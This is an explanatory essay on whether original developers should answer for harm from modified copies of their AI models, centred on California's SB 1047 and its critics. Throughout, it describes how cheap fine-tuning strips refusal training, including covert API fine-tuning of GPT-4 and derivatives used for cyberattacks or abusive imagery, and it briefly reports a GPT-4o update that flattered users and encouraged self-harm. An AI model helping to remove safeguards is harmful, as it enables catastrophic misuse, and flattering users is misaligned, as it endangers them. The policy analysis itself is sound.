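# Whether original AI developers should answer for harm done with modified versions of their models

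## Base models, modified copies and the kinds of responsibility at issue

After a company trains and releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, other people often adapt it for their own purposes. Many of these adaptations are useful, such as those for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But some people remove a model's protections or teach it something dangerous, and others adapt it badly. When an adapted copy injures someone, the victim can seek redress from the person who changed the model, the person who used it and the company that trained it. Whether that company should answer for the harm became a public controversy in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, still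 found it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a freely downloadable model for harmful ends.

The original developer is the company or person that trained a model. The base model is that model as the developer released it, including any safety training, though engineers often use the term more narrowly for a model that has had only its first round of training. A modifier is anyone who changes someone else's model and uses or shares the result, and the changed copy is a derivative.

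### What a modifier can change

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a modern language model, the function consists of a vast array of numbers called weights. The model converts text into numbers, multiplies them through the array and converts the result back into text. The weights start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them, so engineers don't choose them one by one. The program gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and changes the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After this process has been repeated enough times, over much of the text on the internet, the model predicts text well but does little else.

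Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights using additional data, usually far less than the first round of training needed. Original developers fine-tune their own models to follow instructions, write better code and refuse dangerous requests. Training a model to refuse is one kind of safeguard, and another is separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs.

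Anyone with access to the weights can use the same technique. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, according to research reviewed in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). A modifier can therefore change part of a model's behavior with far fewer resources than the original developer needed.

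Some modifications leave the weights alone. A modifier can give a model tools, such as a search engine or control of a computer, or write new standing instructions for it. A modifier can also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that breaks a task into steps, passes results from one step to the next and lets the model act on its own for long stretches. These additions can make a model much more capable. Williams and colleagues review research on improvements that include fine-tuning and scaffolding, and most of these improvements raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

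The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined "post-training modification" to cover any means of changing a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. This definition comes from the copy of the bill at AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

How much of this an outsider can do depends on how the model is released. People can reach a closed model only through the original developer's own service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. Other arrangements fall between a simple chat application and a full download, and most of them use an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model.

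| Form of access | What others can change | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Only the requests they type | Monitor use, correct the model, suspend users, withdraw the model |
| API | Requests, standing instructions, tools and surrounding software | The same |
| Fine-tuning through an API | All of these, and the weights of a copy that stays on the developer's service | The same, and also screen the training data and shut down the copy |
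| Open weights | Everything, including any filters supplied with the model | Publish a better version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but not recall copies |

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between the top and bottom of the table. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

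Closed models can be modified too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to defeat the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as those of the open-weight Llama 2. Another team, cited by Williams and colleagues, covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. Ramakrishnan accepts the point but still thinks the closed route is safer, because a developer with the staff and systems to notice the problem can cut off access. The two forms of release differ mostly in how much power the developer has after the modification. A developer can also take a middle position by giving its weights privately to a chosen partner. It then loses much of its technical control, but it knows who has the model and can set terms by contract.

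### Three kinds of modification

Williams and colleagues distinguish modifications that compromise a model's safety features from those that improve its capabilities, and note that either can raise risk by accident. Treating changes made by careless but well-meaning people as a third kind helps with questions of responsibility.

A modifier may remove the safeguards from a model that already had a dangerous ability but was prevented from using it by its training or filters. Such an ability is called a latent capability. Removing safety training costs little and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact, so the modifier's own contribution may be small. The original developer built both the dangerous ability and the safeguards, and an argument about its responsibility will depend on whether it should have released a model with that ability when it could foresee the loss of the safeguards.

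A modifier may instead add a capability by supplying data, tools or training that the base model lacked. Original developers can make this necessary by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. Casper and colleagues report that several teams have greatly reduced what models know about biological threats in this way, but that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Even where it works, the base model still provides the general ability to read, reason and write code, without which the modifier's dangerous data would be of little use. The original developer has therefore contributed to the resulting capability, even though it did not supply the dangerous part.

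Careless adaptation for a legitimate purpose is a different case, because the modifier does not want to make the model more dangerous. The new version may do its job badly, and it may also lose its safeguards as a side effect. Williams and colleagues describe a study which found that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign datasets can weaken the safety training of both open-weight and API-accessible models. The modifier may not realize this has happened, because they know only part of how the original developer built the model.

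A little fine-tuning or scaffolding sometimes improves a model's performance at a task enormously, and it can be hard to tell whether the modifier uncovered a latent ability or added a new one. Ramakrishnan points out that the original developer faces the same difficulty before release, because the best ways to draw out a model's abilities may become clear only later. The defense that "the model could not do that when we released it" is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least where a small change was enough to produce the ability.

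### What it means to answer for a harm

People who agree that an original developer should "answer for" a modified model may have quite different things in mind.

One kind of responsibility is a legal duty that applies before release. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable catastrophic harm, and to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Reasonable care means the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same position. A developer can breach such a duty on the day of release, even if no one ever misuses the model.

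A fine is another kind of responsibility. The state collects it, so it may deter other developers but does not compensate the victim, and its size need not match anyone's loss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's reading of the bill, put the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, and the fine for later violations at 30 percent.

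Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a victim may seek damages on several grounds. In negligence, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every sensible precaution. American courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example, and a number of legal scholars would extend it to AI.

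Product liability makes those who sell or distribute a defective product answer for the injuries it causes, and parts of it are strict. Whether it covers AI is uncertain in the United States, where no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan observes that product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so even if courts ruled that models are products, it may not cover many open-weight releases, which are free to use.

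The last kind of responsibility is moral blame, which depends on what the developer knew, what it intended and what else it could have done. Blame does not require a court or a statute. Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another, so one can fully condemn a criminal who modifies a model and still think that the original developer behaved badly.

A developer can bear any one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. One that skips a mandatory test has broken its duty and may owe a fine, but it owes no damages if nobody is hurt. Under strict liability, a careful developer may owe millions in damages and deserve no blame. If two developers skip the same test and a criminal happens to harm someone with only one of their models, only that model's developer faces a victim in court, though many people would blame both equally.

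Harm caused by carelessness can also go without a legal remedy. Ramakrishnan imagines a negligent developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the customer would have no negligence claim. He calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to close it.

### Four test cases

Ramakrishnan also supplies the first of four test cases. In the hospital case, a developer agrees to give a university a copy of its newest model's weights, and the university fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university does this negligently, the model makes a wrong diagnosis, and a patient suffers. The university may well be liable. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay too, unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would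 be careless. He argues that strict liability in such a case would discourage developers from sharing models for valuable uses. But he also finds indefensible the view that developers should owe nothing for the misuse or modification they foreseeably enable. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had grounds for suspicion could be liable for ignoring them, which is a reasonable standard for a developer that has chosen its partner.

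In the stripped-safeguard case, a stranger downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uses it in a cyberattack that shuts down a power company. The developer has never heard of the attacker and cannot switch the copy off. But the hacking ability was latent in the base model, and the developer put it there. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned and shared open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks, so the case is plausible. However, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of concrete harm from modified models. They suspect this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

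The added-capability case tests how much harm a developer can prevent by taking precautions. Suppose the developer filtered the literature on dangerous viruses out of its training data before releasing the weights. A modifier gathers that literature and trains the model on it, and someone uses the derivative to prepare a biological attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently burdensome. If they are right, requiring safeguards that cannot be undone would amount to banning open release, and the practical question is how difficult the developer should have to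 make the modifier's work.

In the image case, someone fine-tunes an image generator to make sexual images of real people and publishes them. This is the best documented of the four cases. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Williams and colleagues think it plausible that modified models also produced some of the pornographic deepfakes of celebrities in the news. The modification is mixed, because the base model may already be able to draw faces and bodies, while the modifier removes whatever kept it from drawing them naked and may add photographs of a particular person. The victim's loss is largely distress and humiliation, unlike a patient's injury or a power company's damage. That puts the case close to Ramakrishnan's black hole, where even a victim who could prove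 that the original developer was careless might have no negligence claim against it, however strong the moral case.

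## What SB 1047 would have required for modified copies

SB 1047 placed its main duties on whoever did the expensive training. Under the final text, the original developer had to take reasonable care, before release, that neither the model nor altered copies of it would cause a catastrophe. Someone who fine-tuned one of the largest models became a developer under the bill only if the fine-tuning run was very large and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise they had no duties, even if they fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between February 7 and September 3, and the line between original developer and modifier changed several times.

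### How the line moved during 2024

The first version of Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and models of similar ability. It defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The term excluded only models trained entirely independently, so a modified copy remained a derivative however much work the modifier put into it.

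The main duties fell on the developer of the original, "nonderivative" model. Before training, it had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was an ability to help cause mass casualties with, for example, biological weapons, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably severe harm. An ability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and it could count even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. A developer therefore could not rely on its model, as released, refusing dangerous requests or handling them badly.

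A developer that could not rule out such a capability could still have released the model, but it would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to keep people from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and from creating a derivative that someone else then used to cause one. It would also have had to set reasonable requirements for the makers of derivatives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, described a further "continuing responsibility" to reevaluate the safeguards, as far as was reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, no developer of an open-weight model could have fully ensured this.

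The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made the early safety determination optional. It also required developers to consider, as part of testing, whether someone could use a covered model to make dangerous modifications or to build another covered model. It did not change the definition of a derivative. Under that definition, a company could download a released model, train it for longer than the original developer had, and still count as having made only a derivative. The original developer would keep the duties for what was in substance someone else's model. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the June amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill's aims, called this the biggest issue with the earlier text.

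Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, which set the first threshold, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. Mowshowitz had suggested a similar rule, reasoning that a modifier who adds that much takes on responsibility for the model, while below that level the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences. Modifiers could not apply the threshold without knowing how much computation the original had used, so the text also required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give them enough information to tell whether they had crossed it.

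A percentage threshold has the drawback of allowing more modification as the original model's training compute grows. The threshold was 2.5×10^25 operations for an original trained with 10^26, and 2.5×10^26 for one trained with 10^27. In the second case, a modifier could have done more than twice the training that made a model "covered" and still left the duties with the original developer.

Amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold before the end of the month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, put the new threshold at 3×10^25 operations. A fine-tuned copy at or above that threshold would have been a new covered model, and its maker a developer. The amendments also dropped the early exemption and the idea of a hazardous capability.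 Developers would instead have had to provide reasonable assurance that neither a covered model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed the clause about experts who fine-tune a model to expose its abilities but kept the duty to consider modification.

The last large changes were announced on August 15. According to Tech Policy Press, these amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and adjusted the fine-tuning threshold to protect startups. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate followed the next day, 30 to 9.

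The change to reasonable care made the standard more familiar, since California's general negligence law already used it. It also made a developer's position easier to defend, because a developer that had tested seriously for modification and adopted sensible safeguards could argue that it had done its duty even if a modifier later defeated them.

### Who counted as the developer

The enrolled text of California's SB 1047, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have assessed the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as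 a company that had trained one from scratch.

Both the computation and the cost conditions had to hold. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. A modifier who spent less than $10 million would therefore have had no duties, whatever computation thresholds the agency set.

To count as a developer, a modifier also had to do the full amount of fine-tuning personally. Several people often modify the same open-weight model, and someone who downloads it may not know how much fine-tuning others have done. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that fine-tuning by earlier people would not count against a later modifier, and that common-law standards would deal with people who coordinated their runs. If five unconnected people each spent $3 million fine-tuning the same model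 in turn, the final version would contain $15 million of fine-tuning, but none of the five would be a developer, and the duties would remain with the company that trained the base model.

Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, or $110 million on older rented chips. At the lower price, a model needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to pass the $100 million mark. The Assembly committee wrote in June 2024 that the bill concerned models so advanced that they were not yet known to exist. The table applies the lower price to three fine-tuning runs on a covered model and shows the result the bill's supporters intended.

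| Computation used in fine-tuning | Approximate cost | Compared with the threshold | Who had the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | $70 | 300,000 times below | The original developer |
| 2×10^25 operations | $14 million | Two-thirds of it | The original developer |
| 4×10^25 operations | $28 million | One-third above | The modifier, as developer of a new covered model |

The smallest of these runs is the most relevant to misuse. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), by a common rule of thumb. For a model with 400 billion weights, 10^20 operations would cover about 40 million tokens, roughly the text of 300 books. Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could do a great deal of training with that much text and stay far below the threshold.

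The person in the stripped-safeguard case would therefore have had no duties under SB 1047. They would still have been subject to criminal law and ordinary tort law, which the bill expressly left in place. The bill placed its requirements on the company that had trained the model, because that company could test and protect the model before anyone downloaded it.

In the middle run, a company spends $14 million adapting a model. A company that can do this is a sophisticated business and may understand the adapted version better than anyone else does, yet the bill would not have required it to test that version. The original developer would have had to anticipate the project before releasing its model, even though it might never have heard of the project.

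### The missing derivatives

The enrolled text defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy qualified only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The table simplifies this by counting every fine-tuned copy below the threshold as a derivative, regardless of what the fine-tuning cost.

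The cost condition in the bill's definition of a derivative is backwards. A fine-tuned copy became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a derivative should have been any copy that fell short on either count. The drafters reversed the operations condition but not the cost condition. Read literally, the clause covers fine-tuning below 3×10^25 operations only if it cost more than $10 million. At Clark's lower price, only runs between about 1.4×10^25 and 3×10^25 operations would qualify. The $14 million run in the table is a derivative, but the $70 run is not.

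Falling computing prices would have worsened this problem. Once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, a run of 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, and no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions in this part of the definition.

The mistake probably dates from August. The committee's June summary had no cost condition for derivatives, and Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) describes none in the July version. The condition appears in the California Legislature's text of August 22, a week after the $10 million threshold was announced. Someone seems to have added the same words to both definitions, although only the definition of a covered model needed them in that form.

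Summaries of the bill generally gave the clause a more sensible meaning than its words had. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation sympathetic to the bill, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. Pillsbury, a law firm, likewise included any fine-tuned covered model. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treats a fine-tuned model as a derivative until it reaches 3×10^25 operations. By contrast, the law firm Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) describes fine-tuned derivatives as needing at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. Gibson Dunn, in *Regulating the Future* (2024), called the definitions expansive and expected them to cover many later modifications. No contemporary commentator appears to have pointed out the discrepancy.

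The unclear definition of a derivative would have mattered most for the cheap removal of safeguards, which is usually done by fine-tuning. A developer could have argued in court that its duty to protect derivatives did not extend to a copy that someone had altered for $70. That argument had some force, because courts start with the words of a statute, but there were good replies. The bill's separate definition of "post-training modification" included fine-tuning of any size, so the developer would still have had to test for it. A copy running inside other software might have counted as a derivative simply because it was part of that software. The victim's side could also have argued that the covered model itself had materially enabled the harm. Finally, the bill was to be interpreted liberally in line with its purposes, and exempting nearly all real fine-tuning would have defeated them. A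 court would probably have followed the summaries, but better drafting would have prevented the dispute.

### Duties that reached derivatives

The original developer's duties would have begun before training. The developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a version with sensitive details removed. The protocol had to include tests of whether the model, and separately its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to explain in detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modification.

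To meet this requirement, a developer would have had to consider likely changes to its model as well as test the version it intended to release. It could, for instance, fine-tune a copy itself or give it better tools. The bill didn't prescribe particular tests, but it required developers to record those used in the pre-release assessment in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them.

Besides derivatives, the protocol would have had to cover the possibility that someone might use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The original developer would therefore have had to think about very large modifications in advance, even though the modifier would have become responsible for the resulting model.

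Before releasing a model, or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess its dangers and take reasonable care over safeguards. The safeguards would have had to cover derivatives as well as the model itself. If tests showed that a day of fine-tuning made a model capable of attacking power grids, refusal training alone would have been hard to defend as an appropriate safeguard for an open release. The developer might have had to filter the training data, limit access to the weights, or delay the release until defenders had prepared.

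The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible," that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, to the model or derivative that caused them. For a closed model, the developer could have done much of this tracing with its own records of use. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what happens on other people's computers, and someone who modifies the model may be able to remove an identifying mark along with the safeguards. What the bill required of that developer would therefore have depended largely on how "to the extent reasonably possible" was interpreted.

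Finally, the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the strictest duty because a developer could not meet it with paperwork. If no available safeguard could reduce the risk of an open release to a reasonable level, the release was unlawful. The word "unreasonable" left room for judgment, and a small chance of misuse was not enough by itself to make a release unlawful.

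To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Either side could have used the comparison with other developers, since an open-weight developer might have pointed out that its rivals also released weights, while the attorney general might have pointed to rivals that had tested much more thoroughly for modification.

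The developer's duties would have continued in a limited form after release. It would have had to reevaluate its safeguards and procedures every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. But the developer would not automatically have been in breach if someone modified the model and defeated a safeguard. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had failed in one of its own duties.

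### Copies beyond the developer's control and harms outside the bill

Some people initially worried that the bill would require developers to switch off copies they could no longer reach. The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the control of an unspecified "person". The June 5 text named the developer of the original model and operators of computing clusters. It also exempted models released under a standard license that the developer had not negotiated individually.

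The enrolled version had a simpler rule, which would have required developers to be able to stop training and any covered models and derivatives they controlled. The Assembly committee had already assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The duty to report incidents within 72 hours was similarly limited to those that affected the developer's covered model or a derivative under its control.

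Mowshowitz thought this gave open-weight models an exception that undermined the rule's purpose. A shutdown is most useful when a model is doing serious damage, and a model that has spread across thousands of computers is the hardest to stop. But developers could not have fulfilled a duty to recall those copies. The bill would instead have required them to consider, before release, what people might do with copies they could not retrieve.

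Even for the modified copies it reached, the bill covered only catastrophic harms, which it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight and its conduct would have been a serious crime if committed by a person. The definition also included other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

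The bill excluded three kinds of harm, one of them being harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion would have protected the developer of a model that repeated instructions from a public website, but not necessarily one whose model turned scattered technical papers into a plan that an ordinary person could follow. It would also have done little for the developer if the model carried out a cyberattack itself, because the harm would then have come from the model's actions as well as from the information it supplied.

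Another exclusion applied when a covered model was combined with other software but did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. If an attacker used a complete hacking program and asked a model only to translate its menus, the model's developer would not have had to answer for a critical harm. The remaining exclusion covered harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or "materially enabled". The bill did not define that phrase.

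These limits put two of the four test cases outside the bill's scope. The misdiagnosed patient and the person in the sexual images were both seriously harmed, but neither case was a catastrophe. The cyberattack on the power company would qualify if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The biological attack fits most clearly, provided it killed or injured enough people and the base model contributed materially to it. Even then, a developer that had filtered its data and tested how easily a modifier could restore the missing knowledge would have had a good argument that it took reasonable care.

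### How large the penalties could be

Under the enrolled bill's enforcement section, only the attorney general could sue for a breach of these duties. Civil penalties applied only to violations on or after January 1, 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Earlier versions based the caps on all development costs except labor. The enrolled bill instead valued computation at market prices, which made it harder for a company to lower its maximum penalty through creative accounting.

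A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so the maximum penalty a court could have imposed always exceeded $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a model trained with $400 million of computation, the maximums would have been $40 million and $120 million.

The bill was less clear about the penalty for a company that spent heavily on modifying a model. If a company spent $12 million fine-tuning a covered model, the maximum penalty for a first violation might be based on that amount alone, which would make it $1.2 million, or on the cost of the original training as well. The bill referred to the computation "used to train the covered model" but did not specify whether that included the original training.

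The bill's civil penalties were small compared with the harms it was meant to prevent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum first penalty was $10 million, or 2 percent of the $500 million used to define a critical harm. A model would have had to cost at least $5 billion to train for a first penalty to reach $500 million. The cap applied only to the civil penalty, and the attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages, legal fees and a court order against the developer. After a catastrophe, damages would have been a far greater financial threat. The bill also voided contract terms that tried to shift this liability to users in exchange for access.

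### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

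The message did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open-weight release. Newsom neither endorsed nor rejected the idea that original developers should have duties concerning copies that other people modify, so the veto is weak evidence for either side. His point about smaller models is indirectly relevant, because a cheaply modified copy can be just the kind of dangerous, specialized model he had in mind. SB 1047 was meant to address such a copy through duties on the original developer, but only if it came from a covered model. If the original model had cost $90 million to train, the bill would have imposed no safety duties on anyone, however dangerous the copy had become.

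## Objections from open-source developers and academics

The best-known objections to SB 1047 appeared between June and September 2024, many of them before the legislature had finished amending the bill. LegiScan lists new texts on June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. Several prominent critics wrote in early August, when the July text was current. That text required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The August amendments required reasonable care instead and dropped the perjury clause. Some complaints were therefore accurate when they appeared but out of date when the bill reached the governor. The critics usually said "open source" when they meant open-weight models.

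### No developer can predict every use

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) attacked the July text in a commentary for *Fortune* on August 6. Her first argument runs as follows:

1. When someone misuses a model, the bill makes the original developer liable along with the misuser.
2. No developer can predict every use of its model.
3. It is unfair to hold people liable for what they could not have predicted.
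4. So the bill punishes developers unfairly, and they will respond by acting defensively.

Li's conclusion depends on the third premise, which she does not state. That premise is plausible, and the second is plainly true. The first is the weak one, because misuse alone would not have made the developer liable. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out in an open letter to Li that the bill required developers to consider a short list of catastrophes and adopt reasonable safeguards against them, not to predict every use. The bill also did not cover the "budding coders" Li worried about unless they spent $100 million on training.

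Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a think-tank commentary published two days before the veto, also disputes critics' frequent claim that developers would have to prove or guarantee safety. Even the July text expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and reasonable care was probably a less demanding standard still.

Supporters also replied that ordinary negligence law already applied to developers. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a July 1 letter to a startup accelerator and a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, Senator Wiener (2024) wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model had cost. SB 1047, he wrote, let only the attorney general sue, and only after a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed.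 His description fits the final bill better than the July version, which, according to Brookings, let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Amendments removed that power in August.

The venture capital firm a16z (2024) replied on August 2 that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested, because software usually comes with a contract, and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract. This argument is weak for modified models, because if a stranger's modified model shut down a power company, the company's customers would probably have no contract with the original developer. But the firm was right that the bill would have added protocols, audits and penalties that negligence law does not impose. Wiener left out the cost of compliance when he compared liability under the bill with existing liability.

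His reply also limits what supporters can claim for the bill, because if negligence law already required the same care, the bill would have changed developers' obligations less than either side implied. Brookings more or less accepts this, describing the bill as mainly clarifying what reasonable care means for the largest models.

A better version of Li's objection is that the standard is uncertain. Andrew Ng argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that leading researchers disagreed about what harms models might enable and how to protect against them. A developer might adopt safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and a jury might decide years later, after opinion had shifted, that they were not. Ng's letter is undated, but it mentions the perjury penalty and a five-member oversight board that the June amendments introduced, so it probably addresses the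 June 20 or July 3 text.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or distribute open software and models, raised a related problem on August 8. The July text required developers to identify specific tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance, for derivatives as well as the original model, but nobody knew which tests would be sufficient. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, which left a jury to decide how much testing was enough. Brookings concedes that it is hard to draw out everything a leading model can do and that good practice was still developing.

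Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that the bill would lead developers to copy one another's safety practices, because doing what everyone else did would be the safest course in court. His comment was published with *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, a petition last updated on September 16. The bill did give developers some reason to copy, since it called for comparing their safety protocols with those of other developers. But it also called for assessing how rigorously a developer had investigated its own model, so copying would have been a poor defense for anyone whose model was unusual.

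The bill left careful developers unsure how much care was enough, though it did not punish them for harm they could not have prevented. Doctors and engineers face the same uncertainty under negligence law, but they can consult long-established professional standards.

### A model is a general tool

Ng also thought that the bill made a basic mistake in regulating AI technology instead of its applications. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, worked this argument out in the most detail. Howard, who co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models, published his essay on June 17, when the June 5 text was current. His case amounts to this:

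1. A model is a list of numbers and a short program, which people can adapt to almost any purpose.
2. It harms nobody until someone builds it into a working system and uses that system.
3. Nobody can make a general tool that is useful but impossible to misuse.
4. The law should put duties at the point where harm arises.
5. So the law should regulate deployed systems and leave the release of models alone.

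Howard uses "release" to mean giving other people the weights and code, and "deployment" to mean running a system that uses them. To show how little the original developer can determine in advance, he compares Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, with a derivative called Dolphin. Fine-tuning Dolphin took about 0.03 percent as much time as training the original. Qwen's output called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, while Dolphin's described mass detention, torture and forced indoctrination there. Howard noted that the 25 percent threshold then in the bill would have made the company behind Qwen responsible for Dolphin's behavior.

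The comparison is good evidence that cheap fine-tuning can reverse what a model does, but weaker evidence against the bill, which was about catastrophes, not political opinions. In any case, Wiener wrote two weeks later that no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, so Qwen 2 was not a covered model.

Howard also compared models to pen and paper, which a blackmailer can use to write a note, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared them to a word processor used to write a ransom note. These comparisons work for a model that only improves a criminal's writing, and the bill's exclusions would have protected the developer of such a model, much as the critics wanted. Howard says that someone can use pen and paper to help design a weapon of mass destruction, but this is true of a person who already knows how. The worry about a highly capable model is that it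 could give someone the knowledge they lack or carry out part of the attack itself, which pen and paper cannot do.

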